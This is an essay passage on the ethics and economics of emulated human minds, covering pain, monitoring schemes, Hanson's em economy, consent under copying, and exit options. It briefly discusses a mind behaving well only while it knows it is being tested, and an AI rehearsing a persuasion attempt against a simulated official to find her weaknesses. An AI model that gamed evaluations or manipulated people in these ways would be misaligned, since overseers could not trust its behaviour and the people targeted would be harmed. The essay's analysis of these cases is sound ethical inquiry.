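Even a good environment will sometimes cause pain, and a laboratory may want to study an emulation's response to injury. Sandberg proposed giving virtual mice virtual painkillers. A drug such as morphine makes particular neurons less active by acting on their receptors. In an emulation, a programmer could directly change the corresponding numbers in the model without altering the neurons that control breathing. The programmer could also set the effect to start before the procedure and end on time.

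A virtual opioid would work only if the model included the receptors it acts on. The fruit fly model left out neuropeptides, which include the body's own opioids. A human emulation with the same simplification might be able to feel pain but have nothing for a virtual opioid to act on. The builder could instead block signals from the virtual body, but phantom limb pain suggests that pain can arise without them. Either way, the laboratory should check that the brain activity associated with pain has fallen.

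Removing pain permanently is risky for people. Those born unable to feel bodily pain tend to be injured often and die young, because nothing warns them about a burn or a broken bone. An emulation in a virtual world could repair a burned hand instantly, so it would need the warning much less. It would still need some signal in a robotic body, though mild discomfort or a red light might be enough.

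### Access, Monitor, Prevent

A painkiller helps only if somebody knows the emulation is in pain. Bradley and Saad, who imagined Emma, have proposed a scheme for finding this out, called Access, Monitor, Prevent. It applies to any digital system advanced enough to be a serious candidate for consciousness.

1. Access. Before creating the system, the builder shows that a series of small changes could lead from a normally functioning human to the system. No step may replace more than a tenth of the system or alter its fine-grained functional organization. Nobody has to carry out the changes, but the laws of nature must allow them. If they do, the dancing qualia argument implies that the system's experiences, if it has any, are not very different from the human's.
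2. Monitor. The operator watches for the functional markers of suffering. These include complaints and screams, and also the patterns of neural activity that accompany suffering in people.
3. Prevent. The operator keeps the system out of states with those markers, either by shielding it from whatever would cause them or by changing how it processes the cause.

Bradley and Saad use "normally functioning" to mean a conscious, rational adult without cognitive impairments, psychiatric disorders, drugs or technological changes to the mind. Most software would fail the first step. A program trained by machine learning is organized very differently from a brain, so a builder could not assume that it suffers in the same states as a person. An emulation is designed to have a human organization, so human neuroscience is a guide to its pain. Bradley and Saad conclude that there are moral grounds for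 preferring whole brain emulation to other routes to advanced digital minds. They are only comparing routes, so someone worried about digital suffering could still prefer that nobody take any of them yet.

The scheme has the same weaknesses as the dancing qualia argument. It also requires a proof that nobody knows how to give. The proof has to be theoretical, because building the intermediate systems to test them would create minds that the scheme forbids creating until they have passed. Bradley and Saad call this a formidable technical problem and suggest that simpler systems might be easier to verify.

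Complaints are an unreliable guide to distress, even when someone can make them. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients had pain, and most of those had not told clinical staff. Neural markers could reveal unreported pain, but they would also raise false alarms. If software checks an emulation once every subjective minute and gives a false alarm once in a thousand checks, it will give one or two per subjective day. With five hundred emulated bookkeepers there will be about 720, and the staff may soon stop looking at the alarms.

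Taken literally, the scheme would also prevent a widow from grieving. Bradley and Saad consider relaxing it to permit suffering in lives worth living, if it benefits the sufferer and does some wider good. They worry that each exception would make the next one easier. That seems a real danger when the operator also judges the benefit.

### Editing out distress

An operator could change how strongly an emulation reacts to painful events instead of shielding it from them. Bradley and Saad describe ways to do this that preserve the order of its feelings. One compresses the negative end of the scale, so that a crushed hand still feels worse than a stubbed toe but neither is more than mildly unpleasant. Another moves the whole scale up until even the worst event feels slightly good.

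Some changes to an emulation make it harder for the operator to tell how it feels. If he deletes the neurons that process pain, the emulation no longer has the organization of a normally functioning human, so it fails the test in the first step. He can then be less sure that it feels calm when it behaves calmly. A virtual drug that copies the effects of a real one reduces this problem. Bradley and Saad suggest widening the test to include people on certain drugs, and doctors already know a good deal about how people feel on morphine.

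A marathon runner's pain may not count as suffering because she accepts it as part of something she wants to do. An operator could also try to edit an emulation's attitudes so that it accepts its pain in the same way. Bradley and Saad take seriously the worry that this is brainwashing, but they reply that anyone who creates a digital mind has to shape its thinking from the start.

Their reply is reasonable for Emma, whose makers built her from averaged scans and trained her. It doesn't work for an uploaded mind, which arrives with its own memories and opinions. If the bookkeeper hated night shifts when he was alive, making his emulation enjoy them replaces an attitude he already had. This doesn't necessarily make him someone else in the strict sense, any more than taking an antidepressant would. But it removes one of his reasons to object, which gives the firm a more willing worker.

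The most important questions about editing an emulation's feelings are who asks for the edit and whether it can be reversed. A woman who chooses to dull the pain of a burn, and can turn the feeling back on, is protecting herself. Her approval afterwards is weaker evidence if the edit changed her attitudes, because the edit may have caused the approval. The operator could briefly restore her original settings and ask again. This would hurt if she had been in agony, but it would be worth it before the operator permanently removed her grief for her husband, which may be closely tied to her love for him.

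### Emulations that start out damaged

The first human emulations will probably have unintended errors. Gizmodo quotes a 2003 argument by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger that no ethics committee would approve engineering infants with cognitive and emotional deficits for scientific study. The first conscious machines could have similar deficits and would feel them, but they would have no representatives on any committee.

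An uploaded person might be worse off than Metzinger's machines because she could remember being well. Suppose she wakes with a constant burning sensation, unable to recognise faces and not knowing where she is. The operator's first duty is surely to pause her, which stops the pain immediately without destroying anything. He can then look for the fault in the recorded activity. If he has to restart her, he should use virtual painkillers or anaesthesia and run her for as short a time as possible.

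Repairs may still cause a lot of suffering. If engineers need 200 test runs of ten minutes each to find the error, and she is in pain every time, they inflict more than 33 hours of pain, even if she remembers none of it. They can reduce the suffering by testing parts of the model separately before running the whole brain. *Access, Monitor, Prevent* is little help because a damaged emulation is not organized like a normally functioning human, so her neural activity might look calm when she is distressed.

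If the repairs fail, the operator has to decide whether to delete her. Sandberg pointed out that an emulation might have rights but a life not worth experiencing, or be unable to say what it wants. He asked when to "pull the plug" and whether to store the emulation indefinitely instead. The Gizmodo article proposes a right not to be shut down against one's will, but a badly confused emulation may have no clear will. If the person left instructions before her scan, the operator should follow them, as a hospital might for an unconscious patient.

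Storing a damaged emulation seems cautious because it feels nothing while paused and someone may learn to repair it later, but a thief or a careless successor could run the file while it is still damaged. BioEdge asks whether an emulation is dead if identical copies exist, and whether deleting copy after copy respects its dignity. If a healthy backup exists, the person loses very little when a damaged instance is deleted after running for ten minutes. Without a backup, deletion ends the only life she has left, and is much harder to justify if repair might be possible.

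### Who should go first

Live Science expects researchers to emulate animals before they try a human being. This would reveal many faults with less moral harm, if animals have less at stake than people do. It would still raise ethical problems, because an emulated mouse can't consent, and making an accurate one will probably require experiments on living mice. Animal tests would also miss some human problems, because a mouse can show pain or panic but can't report that its memories seem to belong to someone else.

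Human volunteers can consent to being emulated and report distress. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) discuss how to choose the first volunteer. They mainly worry that an upload might become superintelligent, so they want someone kind and averse to conflict, but several of their rules would also protect the volunteer. They recommend a long training period like that of the early American astronauts, who had about 570 hours of classes in their first year. This would give the volunteer time to understand the decision and withdraw. Otherwise, they fear, she might regret it when she can no longer undo it, or when ethical rules forbid turning the emulation off. They also want her to have been happy for a long time beforehand.

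They set an age range of 21 to 65 and prefer someone in her mental prime. But the available scanning methods destroy the brain, so unless somebody invents a harmless scan, the first volunteer will have to be already dying, possibly with a brain affected by illness.

The three also want to bar the project's staff and their families, who might feel pressured to volunteer. That would exclude some good candidates. Engineers who expect to be uploaded have a strong reason to get the virtual body right, and they understand the risks better than outsiders can. But a junior engineer may find it hard to refuse her employer, and her emulation could not get up and leave as the McGill students could. An independent panel could let staff volunteer while checking that nobody has pressured them.

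### The other people on the street

The first person to be uploaded may want simulated neighbours, shopkeepers and passers-by. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, warn that these background characters might suffer too. An uploaded man could hurt them on purpose, or without realising it if their minds are very unlike his. They could also hurt one another, or be bored when he is away. Some smaller processes inside the software might suffer without being characters. Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in simple computations, thinks the only way to eliminate this last kind of suffering would be to give up computation altogether.

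Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose that an uploaded person should have to sense the suffering of the characters he deals with. Software would measure the suffering and send him a signal, and he would have to stop whatever was causing it. If he did not, the system could stop him. They acknowledge that a sadist could enjoy the signal, or could order one character to hurt another and watch without triggering it. The proposal also depends on software being able to measure suffering in an unfamiliar kind of mind, a problem that led Bradley and Saad to restrict themselves to systems organized like humans.

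It would be safer not to create such characters. A builder could invite real people and willing emulations for conversation, and use very simple programs for the crowd. But the uploaded person may want a shopkeeper who remembers her and worries about his children, and the more fully a program does this, the less confident anyone can be that it feels nothing. A builder could reasonably accept a dull shopkeeper as long as the uploaded person has real friends to talk to. If she has none, the builder should find her some before making the shopkeeper more lifelike.

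## Running emulated and simulated people to get work done

A lifelike simulated shopkeeper costs money to run, and few operators would pay for one just to make a street pleasant. They would run emulated people mainly because those people could earn money. The fear of endless work is therefore better founded than fears based on guesses about sadists' motives, because it rests on economics.

### The brain image in "Lena"

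"Lena" (2021), a short story by the writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about a computer file, a snapshot of the brain of a neurology graduate named Miguel Acevedo. Researchers take the snapshot in 2031, and it is the first accurate enough to run without quickly crashing. For years Acevedo, or an organisation he founded, approves each copy. In 2049 he learns that people are sharing and experimenting on the snapshot without permission. American courts rule that he has no right to control its use, and by the time of the article its copies have lived through more than 152 billion subjective years.

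The article explains in a flat technical tone how to get work out of copies of Acevedo. Operators tell each new instance that it is the spring of 2033, because they have found by trial and error that he cooperates best when he thinks he is a pioneer. If they have to reveal the real year, they say that the original Acevedo is happily retired, since news of his death makes the instance withdraw. An instance does menial work well for 200 to 300 subjective hours, then gets worse, and revolts within another hundred. Its useful life in such a job is about two weeks, after which an operator can start a fresh instance that remembers none of it.

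People have also made some of these economic predictions outside fiction. If copying is cheap, one usable worker can fill many jobs, and an operator will start each instance from the moment when it works best. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) warned that pirates who stole just one copy of a person could secretly run millions more and torture them into working.

The court rulings, the number of hours before revolt, and the ease with which one man falls for the same lie millions of times are plot details. The story never explains why anyone would use an emulated neurologist to steer a warehouse drone when ordinary software might do it, which is probably the weakest part of the scenario. But qntm may not have meant it as a forecast, and later published an essay called "'Lena' isn't about uploading". In *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a MetaFilter thread about that essay,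 one reader remarked that an earlier discussion had barely touched on the story's commentary on the present.

### How copying lowers wages

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out the economics in most detail. His 1994 argument begins with an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't much care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would start from nothing while the original kept her house and her husband. Hanson thinks the lawyer might agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living on a lawyer's wage. She might keep agreeing to more copies until wages fall so low that one more would not be worth it. If a second lawyer is content with less, his copies undercut hers. Most emulated lawyers might refuse to make copies, but a few willing ones are enough to fill the market.

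Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) extends this reasoning to a whole society. ("Em" is his word for an emulation.) He told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of three costs:

W = h + c/n + m

Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one emulation, *c* is the cost of training one for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies that share that cost, and *m* is the extra amount needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware costs $10 a year, *m* is $8, and training a lawyer costs $200,000, which a firm recovers in a year from 100,000 copies at $2 each. The wage is then 10 + 2 + 8, or $20 a year.

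Talent would barely affect an emulated worker's wage. A brilliant lawyer earns more than a mediocre one today because there is only one of her, but emulated workers can be copied. In a passage from his book on Econlib, Hanson concludes that most of the extra pay for being smarter, healthier or prettier should disappear. He expects nearly all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

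Competition would also determine who gets copied. If every worker costs about the same, employers will pick the most productive, so Hanson expects most wages to go to the copies of about 1,000 people, or one in eight million of those alive now. He compares these people to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

Short-lived instances that Hanson calls "spurs" would do most of the work. A spur starts the workday as a copy of a longer-lived worker, often for a task that takes a subjective hour, and ends or retires by the close of the day. Hanson estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because nobody pays for the spur's evenings and sleep. Longer-lived emulations might work 12 hours per subjective day. After a few subjective centuries, they would become too inflexible to compete and retire to slow, cheap hardware.

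### Whether such lives would be worth living

Hanson thinks most emulations would be glad to exist. They would be poor only in that their wages would barely cover their hardware, and they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or dirt. They would spend their free time in spectacular virtual places. He adds that productive people tend to be happier, that emulations would usually have a right to suicide, and that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few centuries ago.

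His other reason is that values would change. Some people would see the end of a short-lived copy as death, while others would see it as no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. People with the second view would accept more of the profitable offers to copy themselves, so after many rounds of copying most emulations would share that view.

One objection on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, is that by his own reasoning, such fierce competition should push wages all the way down to the cost of hardware. The world would then contain a few trillion exceptional people who work at their limit just to live another minute and rate their lives as only slightly better than suicide. Anyone pickier would lose the next auction for computing time. Peter McCluskey, in a review of the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor, also wanted to know whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence.

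The difference is larger than it sounds, because an emulation needs hardware whenever it is running, including when it rests. If it earns *w* for each hour of work and pays *h* for each hour of existence, the share of its time that it must work is

f = h/w

An emulation paid twice the cost of its hardware works half the time, which matches Hanson's 12-hour day. If it is paid 50% more than the hardware cost, it works 16 hours a day and sleeps for eight. At 1% more, it would have to work over 23 hours and 45 minutes a day, which a faithful copy of a human brain could not do for long. Employers paying that little could only use spurs, copies that start out remembering a good night's sleep, work until they tire, and then stop.

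A day like that need not be torment, but Hanson's evidence that the workers would like it is weaker than it seems. If the market keeps only people who prefer a hard life to none, they will say they are glad to exist however hard that life becomes.

### Whether employers would own their workers

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, argues that a large majority of emulations are likely to be "effectively slaves with little human personality" (Caplan 2016). In his view, most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not treat them as human either. Humans would at first choose which brains to copy, and self-interest would lead them to choose docile ones. On Econlib (2016), he asked why anyone would copy Hanson's lively elite when they could copy humble workaholics with hardly any personal life.

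Caplan thinks the main selfish reason for not enslaving workers is that owners don't know what each one can do. Copying an emulated worker solves this problem. An employer could start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, and note the results. He could then tell every later copy to match those results or suffer horrible pain.

In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that slavery pays only if a worker produces much more than he costs to keep. He cites the economist Paul Krugman's explanation of Russian serfdom. When land became plentiful and labour scarce, free peasants could have demanded high wages, so landowners tied them down. Likewise, if an emulation costs $10 a year and earns $100, many people will be tempted to run stolen copies on hidden computers. Hanson concludes that a minimum wage for emulations could increase slavery and that letting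 wages fall would protect them more robustly.

His own forecast weakens this argument. He predicts wages of up to four times the hardware cost, so an emulation whose hardware costs $10 a year could earn $40. A thief could then gain up to $30 a year on each copy, less whatever he spent on training, rest and secrecy. With a million copies, that would be a good business. Low wages also don't protect an emulation whose owner wants a victim or an experimental subject.

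The historical evidence is also disputed. Hanson reviewed the literature on slavery for Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, which treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, and a slave as someone who has lost all of them. The economic historian Bradley Hansen replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. One claim he addresses is that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common.

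McCluskey gave a better reply to Caplan in a comment under his post. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, a human owner who checks on his workers once a day would see each of them only once every three years or so of their time. McCluskey compares them to sailors on the longest voyages of earlier centuries, where slavery did not work well. Other emulations would have to manage them, and he expects those managers to feel for their staff as human managers do. This would not help workers who do simple tasks that software can measure, and they are also the easiest to replace.

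Caplan calls his scenario "a great outcome" because humans would be fabulously rich and he doesn't believe that emulations would be conscious. One of his readers objected that threatening emulations with pain makes sense only if they can feel it, though an accurate emulation would react to the threat either way. But the scenario is harmless only if emulations wouldn't be conscious, and given the arguments about replacing neurons, nobody is entitled to be so sure of that.

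### Whether ordinary software would be cheaper

Hanson's emulation economy depends on emulations arriving while other software is still much less capable than people. In *The Age of Em* he guessed that artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human level by then. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he said that experienced researchers usually told him their field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance in 20 years. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

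That premise looks less plausible now. Language models already write programs and draft contracts, which were among Hanson's examples of work for emulations, while nobody has emulated a mouse brain. In Bradley and Saad's story about Emma, governments have banned more advanced AI for decades, which gives her makers a reason to emulate brains instead.

If ordinary software can do a job for less than *h*, the cost of running an emulation, nobody will run an emulation for that job at any wage. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers how human wages could fall too low to live on if software could do what people do. An emulation would be more vulnerable than a human worker because it needs the same chips as the software, and the rent for those chips goes up whenever they could earn more running something else.

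Emulating a whole brain to keep accounts also wastes computation, because the hardware has to simulate the bookkeeper's breathing, boredom and memories of school along with his work on the ledgers. A commenter on Hanson's blog expected engineers to learn what particular brain regions do and use the helpful parts long before they could upload anyone. Another reader, replying to Caplan, thought computer-driven cars were more likely than emulations with a talent for driving. Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that the two technologies would differ little in practice, because people would choose robot-like humans to emulate.

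The mass workforce of emulated people in "Lena" is unlikely if capable software comes first. People would still have a reason to run emulations when a customer wants a particular person, such as the only engineer who understands an old reactor or a husband who has died, and for experiments on how human minds react. These uses need far fewer instances than warehouse work does. It is also only an assumption that such software would feel nothing, since a program able to do everything an emulated bookkeeper does might raise the same doubts about whether it feels.

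Some companies already sell computing with living human neurons. Cortical Labs in Australia offers a device in which several hundred thousand neurons, grown from stem cells, live on a chip that stimulates them and records their firing. That is more neurons than a fruit fly has, but about a hundred-thousandth of the number in a human brain. Searle's and Jaeger's objections to machine minds don't apply here, because the neurons are living cells. It is unclear, though, whether so few neurons can feel anything without a body or a brain's structure. According to Bradley and Saad, current brain organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory) seem to lack many key markers of sentience, but some researchers think such systems could become serious candidates for it in the near term. Nobody has a test that would settle the question for a dish of neurons, which cannot report what it feels,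 if anything.

### Whether the original can bind the copy

Suppose the bookkeeper signs a contract before his scan, agreeing that his emulation will work for a firm for ten subjective years. The emulation wakes up remembering that he signed and why. People often bind their future selves, with mortgages and military service, and the emulation resembles the man who signed more closely than he himself will in ten years.

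Hanson's lawyer lets her copy begin life in debt for the price of its own hardware, which it repays from its wages. Hanson suggests that lenders could discourage default by refusing anyone whose copies had defaulted on purpose, or by lending to all of a person's copies jointly. Bostrom and Shulman also think that closely related instances might share some rights and responsibilities, for example over their intellectual property or reputation, much as the law holds a person responsible for what he did years ago.

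But someone who takes on a mortgage also gets a house, whereas the lawyer's copy gets the debt and the work while the original keeps everything she owns and gains company or a fee. The original therefore has a reason to sign terms she would refuse for herself. She might be more careful if she understood that, after the copying, a thousand people will remember signing and only one of them will go home to her husband.

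A reasonable compromise is to let the original commit her own property but not her copy's labour. If she promises a firm 1,000 hours of work and the copy refuses, the firm could claim damages from her, since she made the promise and took the fee. She would then have a reason to offer only terms that her copies were likely to accept. The copy would still need a way to stop work, and its right to refuse could be worthless if it carried a debt wherever it went.

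Bostrom and Shulman propose a stricter rule. If a digital mind can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. The mind doing the work must itself agree, so an old signature would not be enough for an instance that now objects. They add that consent is not a reliable safeguard, even for minds as capable as a human adult, because somebody may have engineered the consent, or an unusually compliant individual may have copied himself into "an enormous exploited underclass".

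### One willing person in a million

Suppose a firm offers a million people terrible terms, such as sorting invoices alone for 16 subjective hours a day with no holidays. One person accepts, and the firm uploads him and starts a million instances. Anyone who surveyed the workforce would find that every worker had agreed to the terms, though 999,999 of the people who were offered them refused.

The result is much the same if the others also work. If *p* is the share of people who accept the terms, and each of them has *k* copies for every single instance of someone who refused, the willing share of the workforce is

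pk / (pk + 1 − p)

With *p* at one in a million and *k* at a million, this comes to half, so a vote among the workers on their own conditions would be a tie. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the one-person, one-vote rule or regulate the production.

A defender of the firm could say that nobody has wronged the man who accepted. Few people want to spend a winter alone in Antarctica, but that doesn't make it wrong to employ those who do. The man may love sorting invoices. If so, each of his million copies has a job it loves, and the firm shouldn't be forbidden to run them just because few other people would accept.

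The fewer people who would accept an offer of work, the weaker the evidence that the work suits those who do, because a search for rare consent also finds people who accept by mistake. Suppose one person in a million would be content with the work, and ten in a million say yes because they misread the contract, are desperate for money or are ill that week. Ten of the eleven who accept will regret it. If the firm copies all eleven equally, 91% of its workforce will be miserable, and every one of them will remember agreeing. With decent terms that suited 300,000 people in a million, the same ten mistakes would be negligible.

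An honest firm could guard against this by running one instance of each volunteer for a few subjective months, then asking for consent again before making more. It could also publish the share who refused. But a dishonest firm would learn from the same trial which volunteers keep working when they are unhappy.

A firm does not have to find someone compliant if it can reset the people it has. It could ask one emulation to accept the terms, reset it when it refuses, and try again with different words. If each pitch has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one yes in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The firm could then save the instance that agreed and make copies that know nothing of the refusals. The operators in "Lena" used a similar search to find the 2033 date they give their emulation. Hanson warned in 1994 that someone might combine drugs or even torture with the ability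 to rerun experiments from the same starting point, though he thought people varied enough to make this unnecessary.

Consent therefore means little without a record of how often the operator asked and what he changed between attempts. As a safeguard that doesn't depend on consent, Bostrom and Shulman add that nobody should create a mind that will probably have a wretched life, even if it would be glad to exist. This rule would protect the regretful 91%, but it would also let others overrule a person's judgement of his own life, as outsiders might have overruled the many locked-in patients who called themselves happy. That risk seems worth taking when deciding whether to start a million instances, since instances that are never started have nothing to lose.

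### How Emma's makers treat her

Emma, the composite emulation discussed earlier under consciousness, has no original who could have agreed to anything. She is the central case in Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), which asks whether anyone could make such a mind safe without wronging it. "Alignment" means giving an AI system goals that fit human values. In the paper's story, the company OpenMind builds Emma in the 2080s to end human wage labour and help people live longer.

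She is an average of thousands of brains, and at first she does not work. She spends the equivalent of several million years in incoherent processing, then about a million more in states like dreaming or psychosis, while engineers adjust her by trial and error. Once she can think clearly, OpenMind tests her by letting her believe she has escaped and giving her apparent chances to kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory and alters her brain. It also conditions her with fear until she stops thinking unwelcome thoughts, and gives her an aversion to reflecting on her values.

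The firm resets her to an earlier, fresher state instead of letting her sleep, because a sleeping emulation earns nothing. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. After some 10 billion subjective years of tests on her many copies, OpenMind sells her to the public, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

Bradley and Saad use this scenario, which they don't present as a forecast, to list ten wrongs that her makers would have to avoid or justify: creating her, destroying her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political say. They add that there may be other wrongs nobody has thought of, including harms that a human could not experience or imagine.

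Deception and brainwashing are the hardest of these to avoid, because the safety tests depend on them. A mind that knows it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. But if Emma can never know whether she is being tested, her consent to anything is uninformed, and if the engineers shaped her values, they also partly shaped her consent. She would also have to agree to the process before it had made her able to agree.

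OpenMind could say that Emma benefits overall, because it might give her years of pleasure to make up for the harm and the realistic alternative was that she would never have existed. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from Schwitzgebel: having once supported a colleague's pay rise does not make it permissible to punch her in the nose, even if the rise did her more good than the punch does harm. Pleasure for the finished Emma also could not compensate the earlier instances that OpenMind deleted while developing her. Bradley and Saad also doubt that firms would pay for the pleasure, since most shoppers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that had good lives.

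Another defence is that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, their reasoning will cause the race they all fear. This is true, but it doesn't settle what a single company should do when its rival really is worse, and Bradley and Saad admit that the ethics of such races are difficult. The defence would be more convincing from a company that had first tried to get its rivals to agree on common standards.

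OpenMind might also make Emma love her work. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious instrument whose makers design it to want above all to dive into the sun and send back data. It dies in ecstasy. Perhaps nobody wrongs Sun Probe, but its makers can install its desires at the start, whereas Emma would have to acquire hers through long training, and that training is what needs defending. Schwitzgebel and Garza also think it would be wrong to create a being that happily dies for something trivial, because such a being would lack self-respect. This objection may apply to Emma, since many of her instances exist only to be tested.

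Paying her would be better than not paying her, but she cannot look for another job, may have no access to the money, and works for customers whom OpenMind doesn't control. Bradley and Saad point out that prisoners and slaves can receive wages and still be exploited.

Bradley and Saad's account conflicts most sharply with Hanson's over the destruction of copies. OpenMind splits some problems among copies of Emma that last just long enough to report an answer. Hanson would call these copies spurs and say that Emma loses an hour she chose not to remember. Bradley and Saad say that wholesale deletion of instances plausibly destroys distinct persons. The harm is small if the instance, when its hour is up, is as relaxed about ending as the worker who started it. But if it has changed its mind, the earlier decision doesn't make the deletion harmless, just as a person's youthful opinions about old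 age wouldn't justify killing him at seventy.

Several of the ten wrongs would be easier to avoid with an uploaded bookkeeper. He can already think, so nobody has to put him through millions of years of confusion, and he can discuss the terms before his scan. He also has values already, and his decades of living among other people give some evidence of what they are. The firm would have less excuse for wronging him, but it could still exploit him, confine him and run short-lived copies of him, and it would still gain by lying to him about the date.

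### People simulated to answer a question

Some simulated people would be run only for information. Hanson describes how emulations might settle an argument. Each of two people sends a copy into a sealed computer, where one copy tells the other a secret and they discuss it. The computer outputs a single bit indicating whether the second copy was convinced, then deletes both copies. The people who sent the copies agreed to this, but an AI trying to predict what someone will do by simulating them could create a person who never consented.

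In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm done to simulated minds. He imagines an AI that runs huge numbers of detailed human simulations to learn about psychology, exposes them to various situations and then discards them. Suppose an AI wants to persuade an official, and rehearses the conversation with an accurate model of her 10,000 times, for five minutes each. If the model is conscious, it experiences a total of about 833 hours, or nearly 35 days, of being probed for weaknesses. Since the AI varies its approach each time, even someone who thinks exact duplicates count only once would have to count most of these runs separately.

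Most predictions don't require simulating anyone's thoughts. A power company can forecast tomorrow's demand from past demand and the weather. A café can predict that a regular will order a flat white because he ordered one yesterday. Records are enough when people behave as they did before, or when the forecaster wants only an average.

Records become less useful as the questioning gets longer, less familiar and more specific to one person. To predict exactly what the official would say during an hour of questions she has never considered, a program would have to get her memories, moods and reasoning right, and keep them right as each answer affected the next. One sure way to do this is to reproduce the brain process that generates her answers. A program that does this neuron by neuron is an emulation, and Chalmers's argument implies that it has her experiences.

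Nobody has shown that predicting what people will say or do requires emulating them. Language models produce plausible human conversation without copying anyone's brain, and for most purposes a plausible guess is good enough. Other models could fall between a guess and an emulation, representing someone's beliefs and feelings in some detail, and there is no theory of where in that range experience begins. A cautious operator should therefore use the crudest model that answers the question. This would usually save money too, and Hanson expects that even emulations would find intelligent background characters too expensive for their virtual worlds. A more detailed model would be worth the expense when a little extra accuracy is very valuable, as it might be to a government before a war.

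Acting raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Bostrom and Shulman see nothing wrong with a well-off digital mind playing a bereaved widow, as a human actor might. But a powerful mind could play her by "method acting", simulating within itself a detailed character who really grieves while the actor feels fine. The actor's consent would not cover the character, and the audience could not tell the two kinds of performance apart.

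The operator can also reduce the harm by his choice of question. To find out whether the official would sign a treaty, he can stop the model at the signature instead of running it through the week of regret that follows. If he wants to know how she would cope with her daughter's death, he could make the model believe that the daughter has died, or he could ask it how it would cope. Asking is much kinder but less accurate, because people are not very good at predicting their own grief.

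## Building an opt-out for an emulated mind

None of the simulated officials in those 10,000 rehearsals could have walked out of the room. A human bookkeeper who hates his job can stop working, go home or resign, and nobody had to design those options for him. An emulation has them only if somebody has written software that provides them and the operator honors its choice.

### Five ways out

The possible opt-outs run from declining one piece of work to ending one's existence.

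| Opt-out | Protects against | Who has to act | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a task | a particular piece of work | the emulation, and an operator who accepts the refusal | yes, by agreeing later |
| Pause | pain or panic happening now | software that stops the program, and someone to restart it | yes |
| Move | bad surroundings or a bad operator | the old operator and the new one | only if the old operator takes the emulation back |
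| Be archived | everything on offer at present | a custodian who keeps the file and does not run it | yes, while the file survives |
| Be deleted for good | all later use | everyone who holds a copy | no |

Refusing needs the least equipment, because an emulation can always do a thinking job badly. It is also the easiest opt-out to punish.

A pause stops pain at once, but the emulation gains nothing if the operator restarts it in the same situation. A paused emulation also cannot wake itself, so it must say beforehand what should happen before it is restarted, such as a repair or its daughter's arrival. A pause would still prevent the worst accidents. If a technician leaves an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed with only a text window, from six on Friday evening until six on Monday morning, it lives through 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years. With a pause button, it would experience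 only as much of that time as it chose to.

Moving may mean going to a different virtual town or a different operator. Bostrom and Shulman think that "teleportation" from one computer to another can give a mind what it wants from survival, and need not be objectionable if the mind consents. But sending a file leaves the original in place. Unless the old operator deletes it, one instance wakes up in the new home and another can wake up in the old one, remembering that it asked to leave.

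An archived emulation has no restart date, but it might ask beforehand that a custodian wake it only when nobody can force it to work, or when doctors can repair its damaged memory. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later, once the need for strict safety measures has passed. A mistreated emulation could benefit in the same way. But a thief could still run the stored file, and only permanent deletion rules that out.

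### The parachute in *Permutation City*

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) describes a built-in exit for an emulated mind and how somebody disables it. Paul wakes up in June 2045 as an emulation, or "Copy", of Paul Durham, the fifth that Durham has made of himself. The other four ended themselves within fifteen subjective minutes. Paul opens a menu in mid-air, finds a cartoon of a figure hanging from a parachute, listens to a warning and confirms that he wants to shut down.

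Every Copy must have this exit, but only because international software standards require it. The law doesn't regard Copies as human. Nearly all of them are copies of very old or terminally ill people, and 15% of these use it, usually within hours of waking. Among copies of young and healthy people, 100% have used it so far.

When Paul pulls the release lever, it comes off in his hand. The parachute pack contains a note from the flesh-and-blood Durham, who could not afford another scan and has paid someone to alter the software. Paul then falls back on the weakest opt-out, refusing to cooperate except as an equal partner, and his original at least answers him. Refusal gives Paul some power because the experiment needs a willing subject, whereas a firm with a thousand identical bookkeepers would need any one of them much less.

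Egan invented the percentages, but they illustrate why exit rates are hard to interpret. A healthy man's copy gives up little by leaving, since someone with his memories still has his apartment and girlfriend, while a dead woman's emulation may be all that is left of her. Two groups could therefore dislike their surroundings equally and leave at very different rates.

### What an exit is worth

The main argument for an exit is that it limits how bad an uploaded life can get. Suppose the exit works with probability *r* and takes *d* hours to reach, and that without it a bad situation would last *D* hours. The expected length of the bad situation is

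r × d + (1 − r) × D

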